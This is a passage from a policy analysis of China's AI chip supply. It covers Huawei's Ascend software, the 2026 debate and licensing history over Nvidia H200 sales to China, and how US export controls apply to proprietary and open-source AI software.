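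Portable software can help with the experiments, a benefit that the utilisation figures don't measure. Small test runs don't need one large cluster, so a developer could run them on chips from Cambricon, Iluvatar CoreX or other Chinese makers and keep the Ascends for the final run. Cambricon sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of its annual report, and has reportedly set a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026. At the speed of its current chip, that would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents. But Cambricon competes with Huawei for scarce HBM, so if it makes more chips, Huawei may make fewer.

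Inference probably takes the largest share. At Huawei's conference in September, the company put China's total at around 500 trillion tokens a day, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If the average model used 10 billion active parameters, the forward passes would take 10²⁵ FLOP a day, as much as the whole LongCat-2.0 run. The real average isn't public, and operators avoid some computation by reusing stored results. Even so, a company that diverts 50,000 chips to training for several months may have to turn away paying customers.

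Inference is also where better software could free the most compute. The factor of two in the earlier table applies to training, but inference software varies much more. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens with one inference program as with another. Suppose 60 per cent of China's Ascends serve users and better software doubles their output. Half of those chips could then move to training, raising the training share from 40 to 70 per cent. Together with the improvement from 30 to 40 per cent utilisation, this would increase China's training compute by a factor of 2.3 without any new chips. But cheaper inference usually attracts more use, and companies may prefer to serve the extra customers.

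Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips, which better Huawei software wouldn't affect. According to Blablová and Rahman, about a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, mostly reduced-performance versions, and smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of better ones. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that US rules also let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips through cloud services, though not own them. Nobody has published a reliable count of this rented capacity.

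Legal sales of Nvidia chips could change China's total compute faster than better software could. At peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which are as fast as H100s by this measure, match about 170,000 of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips. About 220,000 H200s at 40 per cent utilisation would supply as much useful compute as bringing Huawei's software up to Nvidia's level, and their buyers could keep using their existing CUDA code.

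## Would selling China more Nvidia chips keep its developers on CUDA?

A Chinese company that buys Nvidia's H200s can keep using its CUDA code. Opponents of the sales worry about the computing power the company gains. Supporters hope its engineers will stay with American technology instead of helping Huawei build a substitute.

### The argument for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years in favor of selling to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In an interview that autumn, reprinted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, he said of American policy, "I think we made a mistake, and this mistake is hard to unwind".

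Officials in the Trump administration have made similar arguments. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, argued in 2025 that selling China a weakened Nvidia chip would keep Huawei from capturing the whole Chinese market and using it to expand abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that July that Chinese developers should get enough American chips to become addicted to the American technology stack. In January 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026).

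Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers write their software for the chips they can buy.
2. Their work improves the platform they use.
3. If the United States withholds Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers will build up a rival platform.
4. The rival will later win customers in other countries.
5. Selling Nvidia chips to China therefore preserves American influence.

Nvidia would profit from the sales, which is a reason to check Huang's premises, though they could still be true. He has said the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion in the coming years, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*.

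### The case against

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could previously buy legally. The H200 also contains a recent type of high-bandwidth memory that the United States bars from export to China when sold separately.

In his main scenario, Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026, about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produces that year. China's own factories could not supply that much AI compute in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote.

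McGuire also doubts that withholding chips creates a strong rival. Huawei can't make enough chips for China, so it has few left to sell abroad. He considers Huawei's slow progress a sign that the export controls work. Democrats in Congress also objected that the chips would help the Chinese military as well as the economy.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Buyers get the compute as soon as they switch the chips on, whereas any influence from keeping developers on CUDA would take years to appear. Supporters of sales have to believe that this influence will be worth more than the compute, and that Beijing will let in enough chips for the influence to develop.

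### What happened when Washington allowed sales

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within American export limits. The Trump administration halted its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). But the Chinese government then refused to let companies import it. McGuire called this refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips.

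In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The new policy also covered AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

Financial Express lists the conditions. A seller had to show that its exports would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. It could ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Eligible H200s also incurred a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

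Beijing sent mixed signals. In January, Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to a report by The Information cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. The officials were also considering a rule requiring buyers of Nvidia chips to also buy a certain proportion from Chinese makers. But Bloomberg reported the same month that officials had told Alibaba and other large companies to prepare H200 orders.

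In February, Nvidia had a US licence to sell a small number of H200s to China but had earned no revenue from them. By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the buyers held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through US territory on the way to China.

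Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His department was apparently not the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said he had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

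ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. By then, each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 H200s. However, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland at around 600,000, which would cost about $18 billion at the same price. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the count is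 too high. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

### Where licensing stood going into December 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese companies remotely using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned five days earlier during a board investigation, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month.

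The halt was a company's decision and did not change American licensing policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that he did not expect that policy to change, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. So, going into December, vetted Chinese companies could still buy H200s and H20s under licence if Nvidia chose to supply them and the Chinese government allowed the imports. The more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

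Neither government had made a final choice. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals used in chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* describes the extension as a way to keep the trade truce going while leaving retaliation possible. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December.

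### Do developers follow the chips they can buy?

Chinese developers largely stay on CUDA, but buying Nvidia chips legally is only one way to get them. Epoch AI observes that Chinese labs increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, as DeepSeek reportedly did for R2.

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Most of this capacity would presumably use Nvidia's GPUs. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also describes a study of numerical patterns in the parameters of leading Chinese open models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell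 to China. This evidence is indirect, and it can't show whether the developers rented, smuggled or borrowed the chips.

Chinese developers write the same CUDA code whether they rent GPUs in Malaysia or use their employer's GPUs in Shenzhen. If the aim is to keep them used to CUDA, renting works as well as selling, and the chips stay outside China, where the US can still cut off access by regulation. Supporters of H200 sales therefore have to explain why Chinese companies should own the chips rather than rent them. One possible answer is that companies can rely more on chips they own, and so have less reason to prepare a move to Huawei.

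The November rule probably matters more to CUDA's position in China than the halt in H200 shipments. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed Hopper sales at the pace of their best quarter would have brought in less than $10 billion a year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. Selling to them would protect Nvidia's income but would not keep Chinese engineers on CUDA. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

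Chip sales also encourage developers to stay on CUDA only if buyers expect the supply to last. Over 20 months, Chinese companies saw Washington stop H20 sales, resume them and approve the much better H200, which Nvidia then stopped shipping. Their own government blocked most of what Washington allowed. A prudent company would prepare its software for Ascend chips even while buying H200s. A longer, steadier period of sales might keep more developers on CUDA, but neither government has offered one.

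### The feedback loop between laboratories and chip makers

Epoch AI gives the clearest account of how customers improve a platform. A leading laboratory uses a chip maker's hardware in demanding ways that the chip maker's own tests may miss, and finds slow kernels, weaknesses in the compiler and memory management, and delays in communication between chips. The chip maker fixes the software first, then uses what it learned to design the next chip. Better chips let the laboratory train more ambitious models, which expose new problems.

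Epoch thinks much of Nvidia's software advantage came from this loop, and Huawei could start its own. Export controls send more work to Huawei's Ascend chips, and a shortage of compute gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to get the most out of each chip. These laboratories may also tell Huawei more about their models than closed Western laboratories tell their suppliers, since many of them publish their models anyway and want a strong Chinese industry. Epoch calls the Chinese loop "nascent".

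Events in 2026 support the idea that a few skilled users matter more than a large community. CANN's public following remains small, judging by the forum activity and GitHub bookmarks described earlier. Yet DeepSeek and Huawei had V4 working on Ascends on the day of its release, and DeepSeek then published a set of Ascend libraries. A count of CANN contributors would miss most of the difference between these users and the wider community, because it would give an engineer who corrects a line of documentation the same weight as one who rewrites the communication library.

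Nvidia also loses something when the loop moves. DeepSeek's models are popular well beyond China, but Nvidia reportedly had no early access to V4, and its software ran the model poorly at first. This is better evidence for Huang's argument than the number of Chinese programmers who know CUDA, because it involves a widely used model that worked well on a rival's chips from the start.

It is less clear that selling H200s would have prevented this. DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips when it did its Ascend work. According to SemiAnalysis, it did that work because it could not buy enough compute of any kind. With more H200s, a laboratory might have assigned fewer engineers to Ascend, but if it was still short of compute, it would have had good reason to use both kinds of chip.

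### How many H200s would change developers' choices?

A rough calculation shows how large the sales would have to be. As in the previous section, it assumes that Huawei makes the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, and that utilisation in training is 30 per cent on Huawei's chips and 40 per cent on Nvidia's. It counts an H200 as one H100.

**(H200s delivered × 40%) / (880,000 × 30%)**

| H200s delivered in a year | Where the number comes from | Useful compute compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
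|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | $2.4 billion of sales at $30,000 each | 12% |
| 600,000 | Chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 91% |
| 750,000 | Ten companies with 75,000 each | 114% |
| 3 million | McGuire's scenario | 455% |

With 80,000 H200s, Chinese developers still have to rely heavily on Ascends for new capacity. Even if every company had bought its full allowance under the May licences, Huawei would have supplied about half of the new compute from Nvidia and Huawei combined, and large developers would still have needed engineers who knew CANN. Only sales near McGuire's figure of three million chips would let most of them ignore Huawei. That many chips would also give China several times as much new training compute as Huawei can supply.

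The central difficulty for supporters of limited sales is that a small number of chips would give China little compute but leave the shortage that makes its developers turn to Huawei. Selling enough chips to end the shortage would probably keep those developers on CUDA for a time, but it would also give up much of the American lead in compute.

The table also shows how much computing power Beijing was prepared to give up. If the report from Hong Kong is right, chips that could do nine-tenths as much useful training as Huawei's entire output for the year were in storage while Chinese companies complained of shortages. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

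McGuire explained the H20 refusal as a bid for better chips, but that fits these events less well. Washington did offer a much better chip, and Beijing still blocked most imports. Beijing might have been holding out for Blackwell, which Huang had also asked permission to sell. But approving only about 10,000 chips per company looks more like rationing. It gives the strongest companies some Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs and leaves most of the market to Chinese chip makers.

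If so, the Chinese government decides how many of its developers stay on CUDA, and the United States cannot make it admit more chips by allowing more sales. The record so far supports McGuire's view that China will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does. For the same reason, the sudden jump in Chinese compute that he feared has not happened so far.

### Would sales weaken Huawei?

When Huawei has sold every chip it can make, ByteDance gets an additional chip by buying an H200. The purchase doesn't replace an Ascend, because Huawei sells that Ascend to someone else.

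Nvidia's sales could still hurt Huawei. A large supply of H200s would make it harder for Huawei to raise its prices as sharply as it did in 2026, leaving it less money for chip design and software. The effect is probably modest while the Chinese government supports Huawei and its domestic competitors for strategic reasons.

Which work developers give each chip could matter more. A company that has both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascends will tend to train on the GPUs and use the Ascends for inference, as DeepSeek did after its trouble with R2. CANN would then improve at serving finished models but get fewer demanding tests of the backward pass, communication among thousands of chips and recovery from failures, where Huawei has the most left to prove. The argument for sales is therefore plausible if it is limited to training. Even 10,000 H200s are enough for post-training and many experiments,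 so a small supply might keep some training work away from Huawei.

A company that can buy only a few H200s may train on them and still port its training code to Huawei's Ascend chips because it expects to need more chips later. Meituan went further and pre-trained LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia's chips, while Washington was already reviewing H200 licence applications case by case.

Huang's argument is stronger in the long term. Once Chinese memory makers can produce enough HBM, Huawei will be able to increase output to meet demand, so each sale it loses to Nvidia will reduce the number of chips it makes. Kress told investors in February that Chinese chip makers could disrupt the structure of the global AI industry over the long term. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease considerably by 2028, although it expects Huawei's chips to fall further behind Nvidia's in speed. If the purpose is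 to take customers from Huawei, sales would achieve more in 2028 than in 2026, but by then Chinese developers will have had two more years to get used to CANN.

### Competition in third countries

Huawei has sold few Ascend systems outside China, as far as public evidence shows. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Ascend chips, but the government withdrew the announcement almost immediately. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered possible customers in the Gulf and Thailand a few thousand older 910B chips but had not completed a deal. With demand at home unmet, Huawei still had no plans for large-scale exports in 2026.

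According to McGuire, the 35,000 GB300s the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei produced in China that year. He also found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated a large AI cluster outside China. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors.

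H200 sales could help Chinese cloud companies catch up abroad. If ByteDance or Tencent has to keep most of its licensed chips outside the mainland, it will probably put them in foreign data centres and may rent out spare capacity. Customers there would still write CUDA code, so Nvidia would keep its influence, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft would face a new competitor using American chips. A sale that helps Nvidia may therefore hurt other American companies, and its effect on "American influence" depends on whether the term means chips, cloud services or AI models.

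The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, takes a more direct approach to third countries. It asks groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, AI models and applications for foreign buyers. Federal agencies can then support these packages with financing and diplomacy. A government that buys one gets a system built around American hardware, and its engineers learn to use it, an aim the United States can pursue without selling chips to China.

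Nvidia's supply is limited, though, so chips for China may come at the expense of other foreign buyers. The January conditions protected customers in the United States from such a shortage, but not those in Malaysia or Brazil. If the main worry is that Huawei will win those markets, it makes more sense to supply them before China.

The November rule may make that harder. It covers shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and sets new requirements for foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes of computing power" to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. A data-centre owner in Johor who loses Chinese tenants can't easily fill the building with Huawei's Ascend chips now, because Huawei has few to sell. In a few years he may be able to, and his memory of sudden American rules could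 affect whether he does.

Chinese models could spread abroad much faster than Chinese chips. A company in Indonesia can download a DeepSeek model and run it on Nvidia's GPUs. DeepSeek's inference software officially supports both Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend chips, so customers can adopt the model without choosing Huawei. But if new DeepSeek models regularly run better on Ascends than on Nvidia's GPUs in the first weeks after release, that will become a selling point for Huawei once it has chips to export.

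### If code can move easily

Portable software weakens the argument for selling China more Nvidia chips because a developer whose code runs on both Nvidia's chips and a rival's can buy Nvidia's now and still switch later. The discount a rival would have to offer to offset the cost of porting measures how strongly a customer is tied to CUDA.

Suppose an internet company has bought 10,000 H200s for $300 million and plans another purchase of the same size. If a port to Ascend costs $30 million, as in the earlier illustration, Huawei has to charge 10 per cent less for the same useful work. If shared libraries and AI coding tools cut the cost of the port to $6 million, a 2 per cent discount is enough, and Ascend prices have moved by much more than that within two months. A start-up that needs only 100 chips, worth $3 million, can't afford even the $6 million port.

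The companies with H200 licences are among those most able to leave CUDA. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have many engineers and can spread the cost of switching over large orders. Small developers find it hardest to leave, but few of them run the kind of training that would teach Huawei or Nvidia much about their chips. The customers whose feedback is most valuable are therefore the ones that sales would do least to keep on CUDA.

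Portability also weakens one argument for withholding chips. When Chinese developers had only CUDA code, losing access to Nvidia meant they would be short of compute and would have to spend a long time rewriting software. Since DeepSeek published its Ascend libraries, others can avoid some of that rewriting. The chip shortage remains, and McGuire's case rests mainly on it, so portability weakens his case less than it would weaken one based on software.

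A laboratory that writes its kernels in TileLang because it can't buy enough Nvidia GPUs will also find it easier to return to them if the rules change. The mistake that Huang calls "hard to unwind" would then be less permanent than he fears, at least for code.

Knowledge built into hardware is harder to transfer. DeepSeek has reportedly been advising Huawei on the design of its next chips, and that advice will benefit Huawei even if DeepSeek later trains mostly on Nvidia GPUs. Limited H200 sales would do little to stop DeepSeek from advising Huawei, because it has been doing so while it still owns Nvidia chips.

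## Can export controls reach the software itself?

American export controls on AI have mostly targeted chips, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover software and technical knowledge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces the regulations. A company that wants to send training software to China may need a licence because of what the software is for or who will receive it. If the owner has published the code, the regulations usually don't apply to it.

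### Published software and listed software

The current exclusion, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified software that the public can obtain "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting code on a website open to everyone is enough. There are exceptions for files that let a machine make a firearm and for some encryption software. The encryption exception is a legacy of the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Today a project that publishes non-standard encryption may have to email BIS and the National Security Agency a link to the source code, according to *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux, PyTorch and many other open-source projects. So there is a precedent for regulating public code, but the remaining requirement is light.

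Exporters of unpublished software have to check a control list. An article on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' articles, lists 3D001 and 4D001 among the entries tied to advanced chips and computers. For AI chips, these entries cover software specially designed for "development" or "production". The regulations define development as the stages before serial production, such as design and prototype testing, while production includes manufacture, assembly and inspection. Operating, installing and repairing a finished product fall under a separate term, "use". A program that lays out the circuits of a new accelerator is therefore on the list, but a library that multiplies matrices on the finished accelerator normally is not. A simulator is harder to classify if engineers use it both to tune kernels and to design the next chip.

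BIS can write entries for AI software. In January 2020 it began to require licences for a narrow class of programs that train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for the unpublished parameters of the most advanced models. BIS never enforced that rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on foreign data centres, formally rescinded it, including the entry for model parameters.

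Software that no specific entry on the US control list covers can go to most buyers without a licence. The main exception is buyers on the Entity List, which has included Huawei since May 2019. Anyone who supplies Huawei generally needs a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, even if no specific entry covers it.

### Four cases

Anyone can download CUDA for free, but Nvidia's licence restricts redistribution, so the toolkit probably doesn't count as published. CUDA is used to run finished chips, so the entries for development and production software don't cover its ordinary libraries. A Chinese university with lawfully bought gaming cards can normally download it without an American export licence, but Nvidia would need one to supply it to Huawei.

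The November 2026 rule may have changed this for large data centres. Two law firm summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), list "associated software and technology" among the items that need a licence to serve Chinese customers above a compute threshold. If "associated" covers only software in the development and production entries, the rule doesn't reach CUDA's libraries. A broader reading would also cover drivers and updates for the controlled chips.

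The legal question is much simpler for an open-source compiler such as Triton. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* lists published source code, compiled programs, specifications and hardware designs as outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A Huawei engineer can therefore download Triton, change it and build a product on it. Huawei's place on the Entity List makes no difference, because the list restricts only items subject to the EAR. The Linux Foundation (2019) took this position within days of Huawei's listing.

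If an American consultancy rewrites a training program for Ascend chips and delivers the code only to Huawei, it needs a licence, even if it started entirely from open-source libraries, because the new code is unpublished. If the consultancy posted the finished program on a public site, the program would fall outside the EAR, but the private technical discussions that produced it might not.

A contract with an unlisted subsidiary also requires a check of the subsidiary's ownership. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, and the restrictions were due to return the next day unless BIS acted again.

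Technical help can count as an export even if no code is transferred. The EAR defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and an engineer can export that information in a video call. She probably needs a licence to teach Huawei's staff an unpublished method for recovering from chip failures, but not to explain it on a public forum, because that publishes it. General programming skill is not controlled technology, and Americans don't usually need a licence to work for a foreign company, though special rules restrict their help with weapons, military intelligence and advanced chip factories.

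### Open projects with Chinese members

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in October 2023 as a premier member, which gave it a seat on the governing board. A company on the US Entity List therefore helps oversee the framework on which most American AI research depends. The arrangement is lawful because the project keeps business and technical work separate. According to the Linux Foundation's guidance, meetings about business matters, events and marketing fall outside the EAR. Technical work goes through public code repositories, which count as publication.

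The division depends on keeping technical work public. The Linux Foundation warns that private exchanges of technical information may not qualify for the exclusion. It also suggests that projects publish their confidential discussions of security flaws once a fix is available.

Export controls have caused more trouble for members-only groups. Gesmer Updegrove (2019), a law firm that advises standards organisations, contrasted open-source projects, which hold most of their discussions in public, with standards bodies that let only members see drafts. In May 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days. In 2020 BIS had to issue a rule allowing American companies to share some technology with Huawei in standards work, because those companies, on cautious legal advice, had stayed quiet in meetings where Huawei was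 free to speak.

A more ambitious proposal concerned RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set defines the commands a processor can carry out, and anyone can design a chip around RISC-V without paying a licence fee. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties urged the Commerce Department to act against China's use of RISC-V. Michael McCaul, a Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get a licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations.

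The specification was already public, so his proposal would have restricted Americans' collaboration. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was studying the risks but had to avoid harming American companies in the international groups that develop RISC-V. Controls on PyTorch would raise the same difficulty, because Huawei could keep using every published version while American engineers would have to leave discussions or apply for licences. The Linux Foundation says that ending the exclusion for published technology would be a major policy shift and that it knows of no current discussion of doing so.

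Fear of breaking the law can shrink a project even without such a shift. In October 2024, Linux maintainers removed several Russian developers from the list of people responsible for parts of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Socket's *Linux Foundation Warns Open Source Developers on Sanctions* describes the removals as a precaution against legal risk. The risk came from financial sanctions, which follow different rules from the EAR and can apply to dealings with a listed person even when the code is public.

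### The chip-design software ban of 2025

The United States briefly cut China off from electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to lay out and check the billions of transistors on a chip. In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to the three dominant suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences for sales to China. Synopsys stopped taking new orders and providing customer support there. BIS withdrew the requirement at the start of July as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports.

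The ban could take effect so quickly because the suppliers knew their customers and could stop serving them. EDA programs usually need an expiring software key to unlock them, and BIS had clarified its controls on software keys in December 2024. Designers also need regular updates to match each chip factory's changing processes. An old copy still works for an old design but becomes less useful as manufacturing advances.

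| Software | Proprietary | Suppliers | Dependence on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading EDA programs | Yes | Three dominate | High, and keys expire |
| CUDA | Mostly | Nvidia | High for new chips, low for installed ones |
| PyTorch, Triton and TileLang | No | Anyone can continue the code | High, but users can write updates themselves |
| CANN | Partly | Huawei | High, with updates from China |

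CUDA comes closest to meeting the same conditions. But a CUDA ban would hurt only people with Nvidia chips, whose sale Washington already controls, and copies already installed would keep working. The ban would also give those users a strong reason to learn CANN, the outcome supporters of chip sales want to avoid. Open frameworks have no supplier that could cut users off, and CANN's only supplier is Huawei, the company Washington wants to restrain.

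Even proprietary software can reach buyers that export controls are meant to exclude. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling design tools to a Chinese military university that used other names. Prosecutors could bring that case because there was a seller with contracts and customer records, whereas a public download involves no comparable seller or records.

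The six-week ban is weak evidence of what a lasting one would do. Many customers still had working keys, and Chinese EDA companies had no time to win much business. President Trump threatened controls on "any and all critical software" that October, again during a dispute over rare earths, but never imposed them. In both episodes the United States used the software mainly as a bargaining chip.

### Acting on the Ascend chip instead

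BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking American law whatever program runs on them, which makes the software's legal status much less important. GP10 is an existing rule that bars people from buying, using, financing or servicing an item that they know someone exported or transferred illegally.

BIS reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed their advanced chips with American software or made them on equipment derived from American technology. Making the chips would then have required an American licence, which BIS presumed Huawei lacked. GP10 applies only to someone who knows of a violation, but knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. BIS's announcement therefore put the whole industry on notice. Lichtenbaum (2025) compares it to BIS's public list of aircraft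 flown to Russia, which exposed anyone who serviced them to penalties (*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*).

BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the controls, Bloomberg Law reported in *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). BIS later withdrew that wording, according to TIMEWELL, a company that sells export-compliance software. The change softened the guidance's tone more than its substance, because it still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad".

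The guidance names three chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples. It covers any Chinese chip above the American control threshold, which would include the newer Ascend 950. One of the tests multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

**1,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second × 8 bits = 8,000**

For a data-centre chip, the threshold on this measure is 4,800.

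According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have also told industry groups that supplying updates for software that supports such a chip counts as servicing the chip. He finds the legal basis unclear, since a software supplier arguably does nothing to the chip itself, and he urges BIS to put its interpretation in an official document.

If the officials are right, the exclusion for published software may not protect an American who maintains Ascend support in an open-source compiler. The code would be outside the EAR, but GP10 prohibits servicing the chip, which BIS considers subject to the EAR. The maintainer would also have to run tests on Ascend hardware. The guidance allows technical evaluation of an individual chip, which probably covers a one-off benchmark but not a server that tests every new version of PyTorch. These risks could discourage American developers from fixing the compatibility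 problems that Ascend users have with PyTorch updates.

The guidance has had little visible effect inside China. DeepSeek and Huawei published their Ascend libraries more than a year later, and Shenzhen's government advertised post-training on 910Cs. China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce the American guidance might break Chinese law. The pressure therefore falls mainly on multinational companies, which could face penalties from either country.

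The November 2026 rule left the guidance's main legal foundation in place. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of its rule on foreign-made chips derived from American technology. If BIS lost a court case over the foreign-made chip rule, or licensed Huawei's production in a trade deal, the presumption against Ascend chips would weaken for every user.

### Nvidia's licence and the copyright in interfaces

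Private law restricts portability at different points than export controls do. Nvidia's CUDA licence bans reverse-engineering, but the ban is a contract term, so it binds only people who accept the licence. Nvidia would have a harder case against a developer who never installed the toolkit.

The term may also be partly unenforceable in the European Union. European law lets a lawful user decompile a program when that is necessary to make an independently written program work with it, and contracts can't remove this right. Whether the right extends to translating a customer's compiled CUDA program for an AMD chip is untested.

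Copyright is less of an obstacle to copying an interface, meaning the names and forms of the functions that a programmer calls. Google copied about 11,500 lines of declarations from Oracle's Java platform so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones, but it wrote its own code to carry out those commands. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use. The court did not decide whether copyright protects such declarations.

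AMD's HIP and DeepSeek's Ascend libraries follow the same general pattern. The ruling helps anyone who imitates CUDA's interface, but fair use depends on the facts of each case. The ruling does not permit anyone to copy Nvidia's kernels, break its licence or infringe its patents.

### The price of restricting open software

Congress could remove AI compilers and frameworks from the published-software exclusion, much as the law once did with encryption. Supporters could reasonably argue that Huawei benefits from every American improvement to PyTorch. Huawei's adapter already breaks when PyTorch changes, and a restriction would make it harder for the company to keep up with new versions.

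But Chinese developers would keep every version already published and could continue the software as a fork, a separate project that starts from the same code. If a Chinese fork needed 200 engineers at $150,000 a year each, it would cost $30 million a year, about the price of 800 Ascend 950DT cards. Huawei could easily pay that, and might share the work with other Chinese chip makers. The engineers would have to come from other projects, so the fork would still slow Huawei somewhat.

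The law would also face a challenge in American courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government can still regulate protected speech if it has a strong enough reason, but it would have to justify requiring a licence for code that American universities and companies publish every day.

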